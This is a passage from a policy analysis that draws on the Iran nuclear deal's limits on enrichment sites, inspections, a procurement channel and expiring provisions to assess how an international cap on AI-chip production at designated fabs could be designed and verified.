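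## Enrichment at one site only, and designated fabs

Paragraph 72 of Annex I to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* restricted Iran's enrichment work to Natanz for 15 years. Paragraph 31 barred Iran from installing gas centrifuges anywhere the agreement did not name, even to separate isotopes of other elements.

### The plant inside the mountain

Iran's other enrichment plant, Fordow, is near the city of Qom, in a tunnel complex that Iran built for its Revolutionary Guards, according to RFE/RL (2025). Its main halls are an estimated 80 to 90 metres underground, too deep for any bomb Israel is known to have, according to the American television station KVIA. The one-year breakout target assumed that other governments could use force if diplomacy failed, but few air forces could destroy Fordow, which made the year less useful.

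The American, French and British leaders made Fordow public in September 2009. President Barack Obama said its size did not fit a peaceful programme. Its capacity was consistent with that claim. By 2015 it held 2,710 IR-1 centrifuges, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, enough for about 2,400 SWU a year. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year, so Fordow would have taken over 40 years to make one year's fuel. Starting from reactor-grade uranium, it could have done the 1,460 SWU needed for a bomb in about seven months.

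### Why one legal site helped

After Fordow was discovered, Western leaders and the head of the IAEA said that Iran should have declared the plant earlier. Iran replied that in March 2007 it had stopped applying the arrangement that required this, which the IAEA never accepted, according to NTI, an American non-proliferation group. Evidence about the plant's purpose emerged much later. The Institute for Science and International Security's *It Fits Qom Site Layout* matched Fordow's tunnels to a plan that Israel made public in 2018, and concluded that Iran had meant to make weapon-grade uranium there in secret.

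The JCPOA allowed Iran to enrich uranium at only one site, so an enrichment plant anywhere else would be a violation, whatever Iran said it was for and however little uranium it enriched. Under paragraph 31, installing centrifuges at an unapproved site would be a violation even before any uranium arrived.

The one-site limit still depended on detecting any secret plant. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) pointed out that Iran had failed to declare three of its four enrichment sites as IAEA rules required. The Arms Control Association's *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program* acknowledges that centrifuge plants have fewer detectable signs than reactors. But a secret enrichment plant would need uranium gas, and probably a second secret plant to make it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections JCPOA Provisions for IAEA Access to Suspicious Sites* quotes Obama's argument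 that inspectors who counted uranium from the mine onwards would notice if some went missing.

### How far Fordow's conversion got

Under paragraph 44, Fordow became a "nuclear, physics, and technology centre". Iran kept 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there and was to convert 348 of them, in two cascades, to stable isotope production in partnership with Russia. Neither cascade had ever held uranium, and Iran had to disconnect both from the main uranium feed line. The IAEA could visit every day, and it measured the uranium left in the plant from earlier work so that it could recognise any new material.

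Two of the other four cascades had to stop immediately. Paragraph 46 let the last two keep spinning empty until the isotope cascades were ready, but set no deadline. TVEL, a Russian nuclear fuel company, began modifying the isotope cascades in 2017 and had not finished by the end of 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran* (2019).

Iran then used the two cascades that were still spinning at Fordow. The IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* records that on 6 November Iran brought a cylinder of natural UF6 from Natanz and connected it to feed them, and within days Iran was enriching uranium there. An Iranian spokesman said that 696 machines would enrich to 4.5 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces New Nuclear Violation*. That many IR-1s would add about 630 SWU a year to the permitted capacity and cut the breakout time from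 11.6 months to 10.2. The Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves* called the step a very serious escalation but not a near-term threat by itself, which seems right on these figures.

The isotope project stopped a month later. TVEL said that traces of UF6 in the shared room would make the isotopes unfit for medical use. Before work could resume, Iran would have to dismantle the cascades enriching uranium and thoroughly clean the premises. A Russian deputy foreign minister had called Iran's move technologically reversible a month earlier, according to KSL's *Russia suspends project with Iran due to uranium enrichment*. The United States had announced that it would end the waiver that let foreign companies work at Fordow.

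The negotiators could have required all four surplus cascades to stop on Implementation Day. Iran could still have restarted them, but that would have taken more work. The equivalent for a fab would be to shut down the surplus scanners before work starts on the new product line.

### The 24 days

If the IAEA had concerns about a site Iran had not declared, it first had to explain them to Iran and ask for clarification. If Iran's answer was inadequate, the agency could submit a written request for access, with reasons, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the concerns. The request started the 24-day limit: 14 days for Iran and the IAEA to agree, seven for the Joint Commission to advise and three for Iran to comply. Paragraphs 74 to 78 set no deadline for the earlier exchange of questions. Only the IAEA could start the procedure, as the Israeli research institute INSS notes, so a government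 with intelligence about a site had to persuade the agency first. If Iran still refused access after 24 days, restoring UN sanctions could take about 65 more days, based on the deadlines the Bipartisan Policy Center lists. Together, the two periods would take up about three of the 11.6 months.

Critics had hoped for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and in April 2015 the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, said he expected them. In Hot Air's *24-day period for nuke inspections in Iran deal is challenged* (2015), Heinonen, the former IAEA inspector, accepted that Iran could not erase a large plant in three weeks without leaving traces, but he was more worried about smaller work, such as shaping uranium parts for a weapon. Truthout's *Ex IAEA Official Uses Misleading Claims to Attack Iran Deal*, which disputes his case, quotes his warning that Iran would have "four weeks to redecorate the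 room".

Defenders of the deal replied that the usual rules were weaker. Most countries with nuclear programmes accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access but sets no deadline for resolving a dispute over a suspect site. The Arms Control Association (2015) noted that 121 countries had an Additional Protocol in force and that only Iran faced a process to ensure timely access. But the Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that the 24-day procedure was to last only 15 years. The deal set no end date for the Additional Protocol.

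The deadline was short enough for inspectors to detect an enrichment plant, because uranium particles are hard to remove completely. In 2003 inspectors found them at Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop even after Iran had renovated it. Heinonen's objection is stronger for weapons work that uses little or no uranium, since a few machine tools and computers might leave no such evidence.

In a chip agreement, too, production equipment would be harder to hide than its products. EUV scanners are too large to remove from a suspected fab within 24 days, but the chips made there could be removed in an afternoon. At 36 working processors per wafer, 10,000 processors fit on 278 wafers, which need only 12 of the carriers that fabs use. Chips, unlike uranium, also leave no residue. Inspectors would therefore need access to suspected warehouses and data centres within hours, while three weeks might be acceptable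 for a fab.

The Joint Commission's voting rule, which let the Western members outvote Iran, Russia and China, would be harder to copy. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to accept inspections, and neither would trust a council that the other's allies could control. If the council needed consensus, either country could block inspections of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would work better here. It lets a short-notice inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Paragraph 74 asked the IAEA to protect Iran's commercial and industrial secrets. A fab has far more of these secrets, so chipmakers would also want strict limits on what inspectors could see.

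### Which plants to designate

Estimates of how many plants matter vary. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to a handful of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers, while Barnett and colleagues write of dozens of highly advanced fabs. The shortest list of fabs would include only the two or three that probably support the 5-nanometre process, such as TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan and its fab in Arizona. The agreement would also need to list the plants that make high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging plants, most of which are in Taiwan.

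Limiting AI chips to a few fabs would not require closing the others. Fordow had centrifuges but no uranium, and a fab could likewise keep its EUV scanners but make no AI chips:

| Type of plant | Nearest equivalent in Iran | What it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Designated fab | Natanz | AI processors up to the cap, and other chips |
| Other advanced fab | Fordow | Phone, computer and network chips, but no AI processors |
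| Designated pilot line | Natanz pilot plant | Test wafers |
| Designated memory or packaging plant | None | High-bandwidth memory or finished AI chips, up to the cap |
| Older fab without EUV or immersion scanners | None | Anything its machines can make |

The list of designated fabs would have the same legal advantage as the Natanz rule. A batch of AI processors at an undesignated fab would be a violation, and nobody would need to prove where the chips were going. This works only if the agreement defines "AI processor" precisely enough to avoid a dispute about every large chip. The rule for machines would be clearer, because an EUV scanner at an unlisted site would be a violation regardless of what it printed.

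A few designated fabs could meet a large demand. TSMC said in 2018 that the first three phases of Fab 18 would process over a million wafers a year. Ten million processors the size of an H100 need about 280,000 wafers, so a single site on that scale could make them.

### Converting a fab

The quickest way to convert a fab is to keep its machines and change only what it makes. The fab hands over or destroys its masks for AI processors and makes phone or computer chips instead. Inspectors could check masks and wafers the same way they would at a designated fab. But the fab could go back to making AI processors as soon as it had new masks, and the first chips would be ready about four months later.

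Converting the fab to an older node would be slower to reverse. Engineers would remove the EUV scanners, set up a process that uses only DUV, and qualify it with customers. Many etching and deposition machines could stay, but the fab would have too many of some types and too few of others. Its owner would also have to compete with older fabs that have already recovered the cost of their machines, so it would probably need a subsidy. A 28-nanometre fab with many immersion scanners would still need regular inspections, because it could use those scanners to make 7-nanometre chips.

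As TVEL objected, enriching uranium at Fordow spoiled the isotope work in the same room, so Iran could not do both. AI processors and phone chips, however, can share a production line without harming each other. A converted fab could keep all its legitimate customers while making a few AI wafers, so inspectors could not take healthy phone-chip sales as evidence that it was complying.

### Whether a fab could stay secret

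Koopmanschap and Barten claim that building a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of the size and complexity required. They give no figures for a fab's floor area, power or staff, so the claim needs checking.

Size is the weakest part of the argument. TSMC expected the first three phases of Fab 18 to have over 160,000 square metres of clean room and about 4,000 staff. At the same ratio, the example fab, with 10,000 wafer starts a month, would need about 19,000 square metres and 500 people. A fab cannot shrink indefinitely, because it needs at least one of every type of machine, whereas a centrifuge plant can be as small as its owner likes. But the Belgian research centre imec has about 12,000 square metres of clean room, which would fit inside a large warehouse.

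Electricity records could produce a list of places to visit, but could not identify a fab by themselves. A fab of the example's size would probably draw tens of megawatts day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and some factories also run continuously.

A country could hide a building by putting it underground, but satellite images could still show the digging. Analysts estimated that Iran's tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, a site near Natanz, were 80 to 100 metres deep, based partly on the heaps of excavated earth, according to UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*. Inspectors would still have to go inside to learn what is there.

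The best reason to believe the claim is that a secret EUV fab would need scanners that only ASML makes, along with dozens of other types of machine, spare parts and visits from the suppliers' engineers. Barnett and colleagues also mention that chip production is fragile. A new fab takes many months of adjustment before it makes good chips, and a secret one would have to manage this without its suppliers' open help.

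The claim is much weaker for chips made without EUV. Suppose a government wants 100,000 working 7-nanometre processors a year and only 20 percent of those it makes work, which gives 12 working processors per wafer. It would need to start about 700 wafers a month. At 34 exposures per wafer, one immersion scanner could make all the exposures in about a seventh of its time. The government would still need the other machines and 500,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the chips would be well behind the frontier. But China already has many immersion scanners and the engineers to use them.

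Such a government would have little reason to build a secret fab, because it could run the wafers through a known fab that officially makes car chips, where the power use, deliveries and staff would look normal. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about construction does not cover that case, so a chip agreement should give inspectors regular access to every fab with immersion scanners, designated or not.

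Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become feasible eventually, as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a violation. They argue that hidden data centres would become a problem first, because data centres are smaller than fabs. A simpler manufacturing method or a good Chinese scanner could make secret fabs feasible sooner.

### The cost of concentration

Putting all production in a few places makes it easier to inspect, but it also means that one disaster could halt much of it. In January 2025 an earthquake in southern Taiwan cost TSMC about 5.3 billion Taiwan dollars (roughly $160 million). A worse one could close a site for months. If a single site made 10 million AI chips a year, a three-month closure would reduce output by 2.5 million chips, and governments could not build up a reserve that large without loosening the limit on inventories.

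Designated fabs would also be vulnerable to military attack. Fordow worried other governments because it was deep underground and hard to bomb, and the United States used some of its heaviest bombs when it attacked the site in June 2025. Fabs are above ground, and even a near miss could ruin one through vibration, dust or a loss of power. Other governments could therefore stop a fab that was breaking the agreement, but a hostile state could destroy a compliant fab just as easily. TSMC's largest fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims and could attack from the mainland.

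Concentrating fabs in one country also gives its government more power to break the agreement. Suppose the world's designated fabs together start 20,700 wafers a month and have no spare equipment. If they are all in one country, its government can seize enough output for 2 million processors in 2.7 months. If three countries have a third each, any one of them needs eight months to seize that much. Iran's negotiators did not face this choice, because Natanz and Fordow were in the same country and moving centrifuges between them did not change the country's total.

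A chip agreement should therefore designate only a few fabs, spread over several countries. Three or four sites would need more inspectors than one, but still few by the IAEA's standards. However, each government would want its own site, and each one added for that reason would increase the world's production capacity unless capacity at another site fell by the same amount.

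## The procurement channel, and approval of fab equipment and parts

A secret enrichment plant would probably have needed foreign goods, such as carbon fibre for rotors or precise machine tools. *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel* (Lincy and Mostatabi, 2018) traces Iran's use of smuggling networks back to the late 1980s. The JCPOA gave Iran a legal way to buy such goods, the procurement channel. Buying controlled goods any other way was a violation whatever Iran meant to do with them, as was enrichment outside Natanz.

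### Who could block a sale

Annex IV of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* and Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, required governments to seek approval before exporting to Iran any goods on two lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries. One list covers goods made for nuclear use, such as enrichment equipment, and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Governments also had to seek approval for unlisted goods they thought could help Iran break the deal. The same rules applied to related training, finance and technical help, and to Iranian investments in foreign uranium mines.

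A company had to apply through its government, which sent a proposal to the Security Council. The Council passed it to the Procurement Working Group, made up of Iran and the six powers and coordinated by the EU, which had no vote on sales. Members had 20 working days to respond, or 30 if one of them asked for more time. Silence counted as approval, but a single rejection blocked the sale. Two members could then refer the proposal to the Joint Commission, which had 10 working days to decide by consensus, so the objector could block it there too. The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) gives the Security Council five more working days to act on the recommendation. The whole procedure could take 50 working days, or ten weeks.

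Each proposal had to name the seller, the buyer, the goods, their purpose and the address where Iran would use them. Iran's atomic energy organisation signed the end-use statement for nuclear goods, and its industry ministry signed for everything else. The IAEA could visit any place where Iran used imports from the nuclear list. For dual-use goods, the exporting state had the right to check, and the Joint Commission could lend it experts.

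That division left a gap, because an exporting government might have little interest in checking its own companies' customers. By mid-2017, no country had reported making such a check, according to an updated edition of *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal’s Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2016).

Some sales needed only a notification, including sales of goods for light-water reactors, for converting Fordow and for rebuilding the Arak reactor. Albright and Stricker report that Russia, with Chinese support, pushed for the Fordow and Arak exemptions. Russia was working on Fordow and China on Arak, so both were loosening the rules for their own projects.

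### Fifty-two proposals

Few countries used the channel. The totals below come from United Nations (2017) and two 2018 United Nations reports, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* and *Sixth report of the Secretary-General*. The last row comes from reports by two diplomats who oversaw the resolution for the Security Council, Byrne Nason's *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (2021) and Frazier's *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024).

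| Date | Filed | Approved | Not approved | Withdrawn | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| June 2018 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| December 2018 | 42 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| June 2021 and December 2024 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Five countries filed all 52 proposals, and a decision took 50 calendar days on average. About two-thirds of the first 16 came from Germany, according to Albright and Stricker. They covered goods such as machine tools, capacitors and carbon fibre. Iran's car industry was the most common declared user, with six proposals.

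The number was low for several reasons. The channel was new, and many exporters did not know about it. The count also left out most of Russia's reactor trade, which was exempt. Some sales failed before anyone filed a proposal. Kazakhstan considered supplying Iran with 950 tonnes of natural uranium, but the six powers advised it not to apply because they would not approve the sale. Governments therefore turned down more sales than the five they formally refused.

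The American withdrawal in May 2018 probably mattered most. Governments filed 13 proposals in the six months to June 2018, but only five in the next six. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran's car industry in August 2018, and Security Council approval did not protect sellers from them. The last proposal arrived between December 2020 and June 2021. The Working Group kept meeting, and by May 2025 it had held 99 meetings, nearly two for every proposal, but had nothing to review, according to the Joint Commission (2025). UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

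### Purchases outside the channel

The United Nations had received no reports of purchases outside the channel by December 2017. In April 2018, the United Arab Emirates reported that it had seized four shipments bound for Iran since May 2016. They contained 40 pieces of tungsten, 10 capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, an instrument that can measure the isotopes in a sample. The United States separately reported that Iran had received carbon fibre and aluminium alloys without approval. It later said the aluminium weighed at least 50 tonnes.

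The UN asked the countries involved for explanations. Iran answered that the exporting state was responsible for seeking approval. This was only partly right, because Annex IV also committed every party, including Iran, to trade in these goods only after approval.

By December 2018 the case against the seized goods looked weaker. The countries that had made the tungsten and the capacitors told the United Nations that neither met the criteria on the control list. The tungsten pieces, for example, were not more than 90 percent tungsten by weight. Another country said that its mass spectrometer did meet the criteria. The titanium rod and the American allegations remained unresolved.

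A rule against buying outside the channel is clear only if the list of goods it covers is clear. The tungsten case depended on the metal's composition, and more than two years passed between the first seizure and an answer. Lincy and Mostatabi noted that the UN did not appear to have asked to examine the seized goods, although it had examined seized missiles and arms. They also wanted Iran to account for any goods that had already arrived, with IAEA visits for nuclear items and checks by the exporting state for the rest. UN examination of seized goods and an accounting of those that had arrived would both have made the rule easier to enforce.

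### What a fab has to keep buying

A centrifuge plant can run for years on its own stock of spares, as Natanz could with its 12,000 stored IR-1s. A fab needs a constant supply of parts and materials, many of them from one or two companies:

| Purchase | Main suppliers | Likely effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner parts and service | ASML, with optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf | Output falls as light-source parts wear out, probably within months |
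| Blank plates for EUV masks | Hoya and AGC | Existing masks still work, but new designs stop once the stock is gone |
| EUV photoresist | A few firms, mostly Japanese | Printing stops when the stock runs out or expires |
| Machines that apply and develop EUV resist | Tokyo Electron | Output falls as machines fail |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and others | Output falls gradually, one step at a time |
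| Inspection tools | KLA, and Lasertec for EUV masks | Yields fall because engineers miss defects |
| Special gases | Several firms for most gases | Production stops when stocks run out, unless the fab finds another supplier |

These times are rough estimates because chipmakers seldom publish how many spares they hold. Past disruptions suggest that fabs can keep running after losing a supplier for longer than the list of suppliers implies. Two Ukrainian companies made about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers of DUV scanners, until Russia's invasion stopped them in 2022. Chipmakers kept producing by using stored gas and buying from other suppliers. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, in October 2022, but YMTC kept producing and later expanded. EUV scanners would probably stop working sooner without support because parts of their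 light sources need regular replacement, but no fab is known to have lost ASML's support for them.

The stocks a fab holds strongly affect how many chips it could make in a breakout. Suppose an agreement lets the example fab keep enough EUV photoresist for 30,000 wafers, three months' supply at its permitted rate. The government then breaks the agreement, and every foreign supplier stops deliveries. If the fab was already making AI processors, it has 40,000 part-finished wafers, which need about half their layers on average. Finishing them uses two-thirds of the resist, and the rest is enough for 10,000 new wafers. That makes 50,000 finished wafers, or 1.8 million working processors. With a year's supply of resist, the fab could make about 5 million.

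Spare scanners would let the fab use up its resist sooner, but they would not raise its total output. A limit on stored materials still works after a government has broken the agreement, unlike a cap on wafer starts. The limit fails if the country can make its own resist, as Japan can, or has hidden a stockpile. At about 2 millilitres per layer, the example fab uses 400 litres of EUV resist a month, so a year's supply would fit in one freight container. But resist needs cold storage and usually keeps for a year at most, so a government would have to keep replacing a hidden stock.

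### Existing controls on fab equipment

Governments already license much of this trade, but their aim is to keep China behind rather than to limit production everywhere. In December 2024, the United States extended its 2022 rules to another 24 types of chipmaking equipment and to some foreign-made tools that rely on American technology. It exempted countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV scanner to China. It began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners in September 2023 and added two older models a year later.

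Rules on servicing are looser than rules on sales. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, including by maintaining machines. The Netherlands requires licences for spare parts and software updates for the scanners under its export controls, but it has allowed ASML to keep servicing many machines already in China. American officials have pressed the Dutch to end this servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would have restricted servicing as well as sales and pushed allied governments to adopt the same rules.

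The closest thing to a procurement channel is the American arrangement for foreign-owned fabs in China. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC had standing permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants. In 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it was ending this permission, and the companies then received yearly approvals for 2026. The department said it would license what existing fabs needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. A production cap would need almost exactly this distinction, but under the American arrangement a single government makes the decision and can change it every year.

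Unlike these controls, an approval channel would apply to every party, so Intel's fabs in Arizona and TSMC's in Taiwan would need approval for a new scanner just as SMIC's would in China. It would also oblige governments to let approved supplies through. A Chinese fab that declared its machines and kept to its limits could then count on spare parts, which it cannot do now. This would give China a reason to join, but the United States would have to give up part of its present policy. Washington might accept that for a cap it could verify, but probably not for one that left Chinese fabs free to catch up.

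### Designing the channel

The Iranian procedure would be far too slow for a working fab. If the example fab's only EUV scanner broke down and the replacement part took 50 days to approve, the fab would make about 590,000 fewer processors. The number of requests would also be a problem, because Iran's channel handled 52 proposals in nearly a decade and a large fab may order that many parts in a day.

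Inspectors should therefore approve most supplies in advance. Each fab would receive a yearly allowance of parts and materials based on its permitted wafer starts, and suppliers would report deliveries without waiting for a decision. For an urgent repair, the supplier could ship the part immediately and report it within ten days, and the fab would hand over the broken one. Unlike Iran when its IR-1 centrifuges failed, the fab would not have to wait for inspectors to confirm the failure. Only purchases that could raise output would need individual approval, such as new scanners, faster light sources and resist beyond the allowance. Those purchases could wait ten weeks, since customers order scanners years ahead.

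The agreement should make buyer and seller equally responsible for a purchase outside the channel, so that neither could blame the other as Iran did. It should also name a laboratory to examine disputed goods within a fixed time. The Joint Commission (2016) allowed its coordinator to return a proposal if the members decided that the sale did not need approval. A chip channel could let companies ask in advance whether a sale needs approval, and it could publish the answers without naming the companies.

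The orders would also reveal trade secrets, such as how many layers a fab prints or when it plans to expand. Samsung would not want the Chinese or American government to see its orders, because officials might pass the information to SMIC or Intel. A small technical staff could read the orders and give governments only the totals for each fab. Even totals can be revealing when a country has only one advanced fab, so some governments would have to accept that rivals would learn roughly how much their fab makes.

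But too much secrecy would also weaken the channel. The UN kept proposals confidential, and Lincy and Mostatabi observed that this made it hard to publish details of how Iran obtained illicit goods. They suggested publishing lists of the goods Iran had sought and the routes it used, so that exporters would recognise the next attempt. A chip channel could do the same without naming legitimate customers. It should also keep a shared record of refusals, so that a company turned down by one supplier could not simply try another. Albright and Stricker report that Russia wanted to delete the records of past refusals to Iran, which would have removed that protection.

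Governments would be tempted to use their votes to help their own companies. South Korea could delay a new machine for Micron to protect SK hynix and Samsung, and China could block High NA scanners for Intel. Japan used supplies as leverage in 2019, when it tightened controls on photoresist and two other materials for South Korean chipmakers during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Production continued, but South Korean companies began looking for other suppliers.

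A single objection should therefore not be enough to stop routine supplies. To block a delivery within a fab's allowance, a government could be required to give a technical reason and win the support of, say, five members out of seven. Requests to increase capacity could keep the Iranian rule, under which one member can refuse. Rivals could still obstruct each other's expansion, but expansion should be difficult under a production cap anyway. Replacing a worn-out scanner with one of the same speed should count as routine.

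The agreement would also have to define what counts as an objection. In August 2019 Russia asked the Security Council to approve an export to Iran under the resolution's separate rules for missile-related goods. Three Council members asked the Council to refuse, and its facilitator recorded the proposal as disapproved. Russia maintained that nobody had formally objected before the deadline, so the export was approved. It was still asking for the record to be corrected in June 2021, according to Byrne Nason. In a similar dispute over an EUV scanner, the machine could be printing wafers long before the parties settled whether the sale was legal.

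## Limits that expire

The procurement channel was due to close in October 2025, and nearly all of the JCPOA's other limits had end dates too. Diplomats call these provisions sunset clauses. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* counts most of them from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016:

| Years | End date | What would end |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | January 2024 | Ban on making IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges beyond research needs (without rotors until year 10) |
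| 10 | January 2026 | Cap of 5,060 IR-1s; list of models Iran could test with uranium; ban on other enrichment methods |
| 15 | January 2031 | 3.67 percent ceiling; 300-kilogram stockpile limit; enrichment at Natanz only; daily access to Natanz; 24-day procedure for suspect sites |
| 20 | January 2036 | Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows |
| 25 | January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
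| No end date | – | Ban on listed weapon-design work; Additional Protocol |

Inspectors would have continued to monitor centrifuge rotors and uranium ore after the restrictions ended, but they would have lost daily access to Natanz in 2031, just as Iran became free to enrich uranium to any level.

### Transition Day and Termination Day

Two other dates mainly concerned sanctions. Both were counted from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, when the agreement came into effect. Transition Day would come eight years later, or sooner if the IAEA reached its "Broader Conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities. The EU would then lift more of its sanctions, the US administration would ask Congress to end the sanctions it had only suspended, and Iran would seek ratification of the Additional Protocol.

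The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal would lapse on Termination Day, ten years after Adoption Day, unless the earlier UN sanctions had returned. Under paragraph 35, neither date changed how long Iran's nuclear limits lasted.

Termination Day would have removed the main penalty for breaking the deal's limits while the stockpile limit still had more than five years to run. Until then, a party could use snapback, a procedure that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Afterwards, restoring sanctions would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The Bipartisan Policy Center noted in 2015 that UN supervision would end early. UN sanctions ultimately returned about three weeks before Termination Day. A chip agreement should keep its penalties in force for at least as long as its last limit.

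### The confidential plan for years 9 to 13

Iran gave the IAEA a plan describing what it would do as the limits loosened. The other parties and the US Congress had copies, but the public did not. The Associated Press reported parts of it in July 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security published its text section by section two weeks later.

In years 9 and 10, Iran would expand its centrifuge factories. From year 11, it would bring the stronger IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges out of storage, build more of them and phase out the IR-1s. By the end of year 13, it would have 2,500 to 3,500 of the stronger machines.

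The exact number of these centrifuges depended on their measured performance. Iran could have 3,500 if each did 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each did 5 or more. At either threshold, the total came to about 12,500 SWU a year, so for most outcomes the plan limited capacity instead of the number of machines. But above 5 SWU the number stayed at 2,500, so machines that did 6 SWU each would give Iran a total of 15,000. The Institute pointed out that this gave Iran a reason to make its rotors spin faster.

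Iran also planned one cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and another of up to 84 IR-8s. The Institute expected 6.5 SWU a year from each IR-6 and 13 from each IR-8, or 80 percent of their theoretical output. That brought the total to 14,567 SWU a year, about three times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s. The Institute therefore divided the official 12-month breakout time by three and got four months. It assumed Iran would hold 300 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium and ignored any uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent and any extra centrifuges in storage. A year earlier, with less information, it had estimated six months.

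The four-month figure is fairly robust. Starting with the permitted stockpile, Iran would need about 4,400 SWU for one bomb, and a plant of that size could supply that much in 3.6 months. The IR-8 had never enriched uranium when the Institute made its estimate, but leaving out both the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades lengthens the time only to 4.2 months.

The plan stopped at year 13, and the Institute found no limit on the number of IR-2ms and IR-4s after that. It reported that Iran intended to build up rapidly to 100,000 SWU a year, enough to enrich the uranium for one bomb in 16 days. *3. Uranium*, a chapter in a 2015 guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, records a disagreement among its contributors about the breakout time for year 15. Some expected two to three months, and others thought it could be a few weeks.

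### The argument over the end dates

Critics said the deal would legalise a much larger enrichment programme once its limits expired. Before 2015, the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching. After the limits expired, Iran could run a plant capable of making enough uranium for a bomb in weeks, and other governments would have no violation to object to. The deal's preamble envisaged treating Iran's programme like that of any other country without nuclear weapons.

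The critics also objected that the limits would end on fixed dates whether or not Iran had become more trustworthy. The Institute for Science and International Security thought the planned expansion would increase the risk of war, possibly as early as year 9. President Obama told NPR in April 2015 that breakout times could shrink almost to zero in years 13 to 15, although the State Department later said he had been describing what might happen without a deal.

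Defenders replied that no permanent limit was on offer. Iran had kept enriching through years of sanctions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on civilian enrichment under inspection. They also argued that the monitoring of rotors and ore would outlast the caps, and that a delay was valuable in itself. *3. Uranium* makes the last point, arguing that without limits Iran could have installed more and better centrifuges and might have cut its breakout time to weeks or days much sooner.

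The defenders have the better argument for the first 13 years. Even at the end of year 13, Iran would have needed four months to break out, compared with two to three months before the deal. The critics' case is much stronger after year 15. Inspectors might detect a breakout within days, but if it took only 16 days, governments would have little time to act.

The delay's value therefore depended on using it to negotiate a further agreement. The Institute suggested extending the Security Council resolution, including the procurement channel, for another ten years. The deal provided for ministers to meet every two years, but they had to decide by consensus, so Iran could have blocked any extension. The United States left the deal in 2018, partly because President Donald Trump objected to the end dates.

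### The dispute over duration in 2026

The same disagreement returned in the talks to end the 2026 war. The United States had demanded a permanent end to Iranian enrichment, but in April it proposed a 20-year halt, according to NDTV's *US Wanted 20-Year Freeze On Iran's Nuke Dreams*. Iranian sources told Reuters, in a story carried by Newsmax, that Iran wanted three to five years. Iran had made a similar offer in February, before the American strikes. The political scientist Ian Bremmer suggested that they might settle on 12 and a half years, the midpoint between 20 and five.

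The American proposal called the halt a "suspension". Hindustan Times' *US wants 20 years, Iran can do 5*, citing The New York Times, explains that this wording would let Iran say it had not permanently given up its right to make nuclear fuel. Both offers were stricter than the 2015 limits because Iran would stop enriching altogether. But a five-year halt starting in April 2026 would have ended in April 2031, only three months after the JCPOA's limits on enrichment level and stockpile were due to expire.

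By June the United States and Iran were reportedly considering a halt of 15 to 20 years (Latin Times, *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment*, 2026). They reached a memorandum that month, but it soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, and they were still deadlocked on 1 December (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). The United States rejected Iran's November plan to postpone nuclear talks until both sides had ended their blockades (The Straits Times, *Trump says US will hold off on new Iran strikes*).

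The length of a halt also matters less if Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent in June 2025, and uranium at that level needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi listed keeping this uranium in the country among Iran's red lines, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026), although Iranian officials had mentioned diluting it under IAEA supervision.

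Trump wanted a deal that would outlast his presidency, according to Daily Pakistan's *Trump seeks 'Forever Nuclear Deal' with Iran* (2026). A longer term alone would not ensure that, since Iran kept to the JCPOA's 15-year stockpile limit for only about three and a half years.

### How a fixed wafer cap loosens

The limit of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges was meant to hold Natanz's output constant for ten years. A fixed number of wafer starts would not do the same for a fab, because each wafer would carry more computing power as designs and processes improved.

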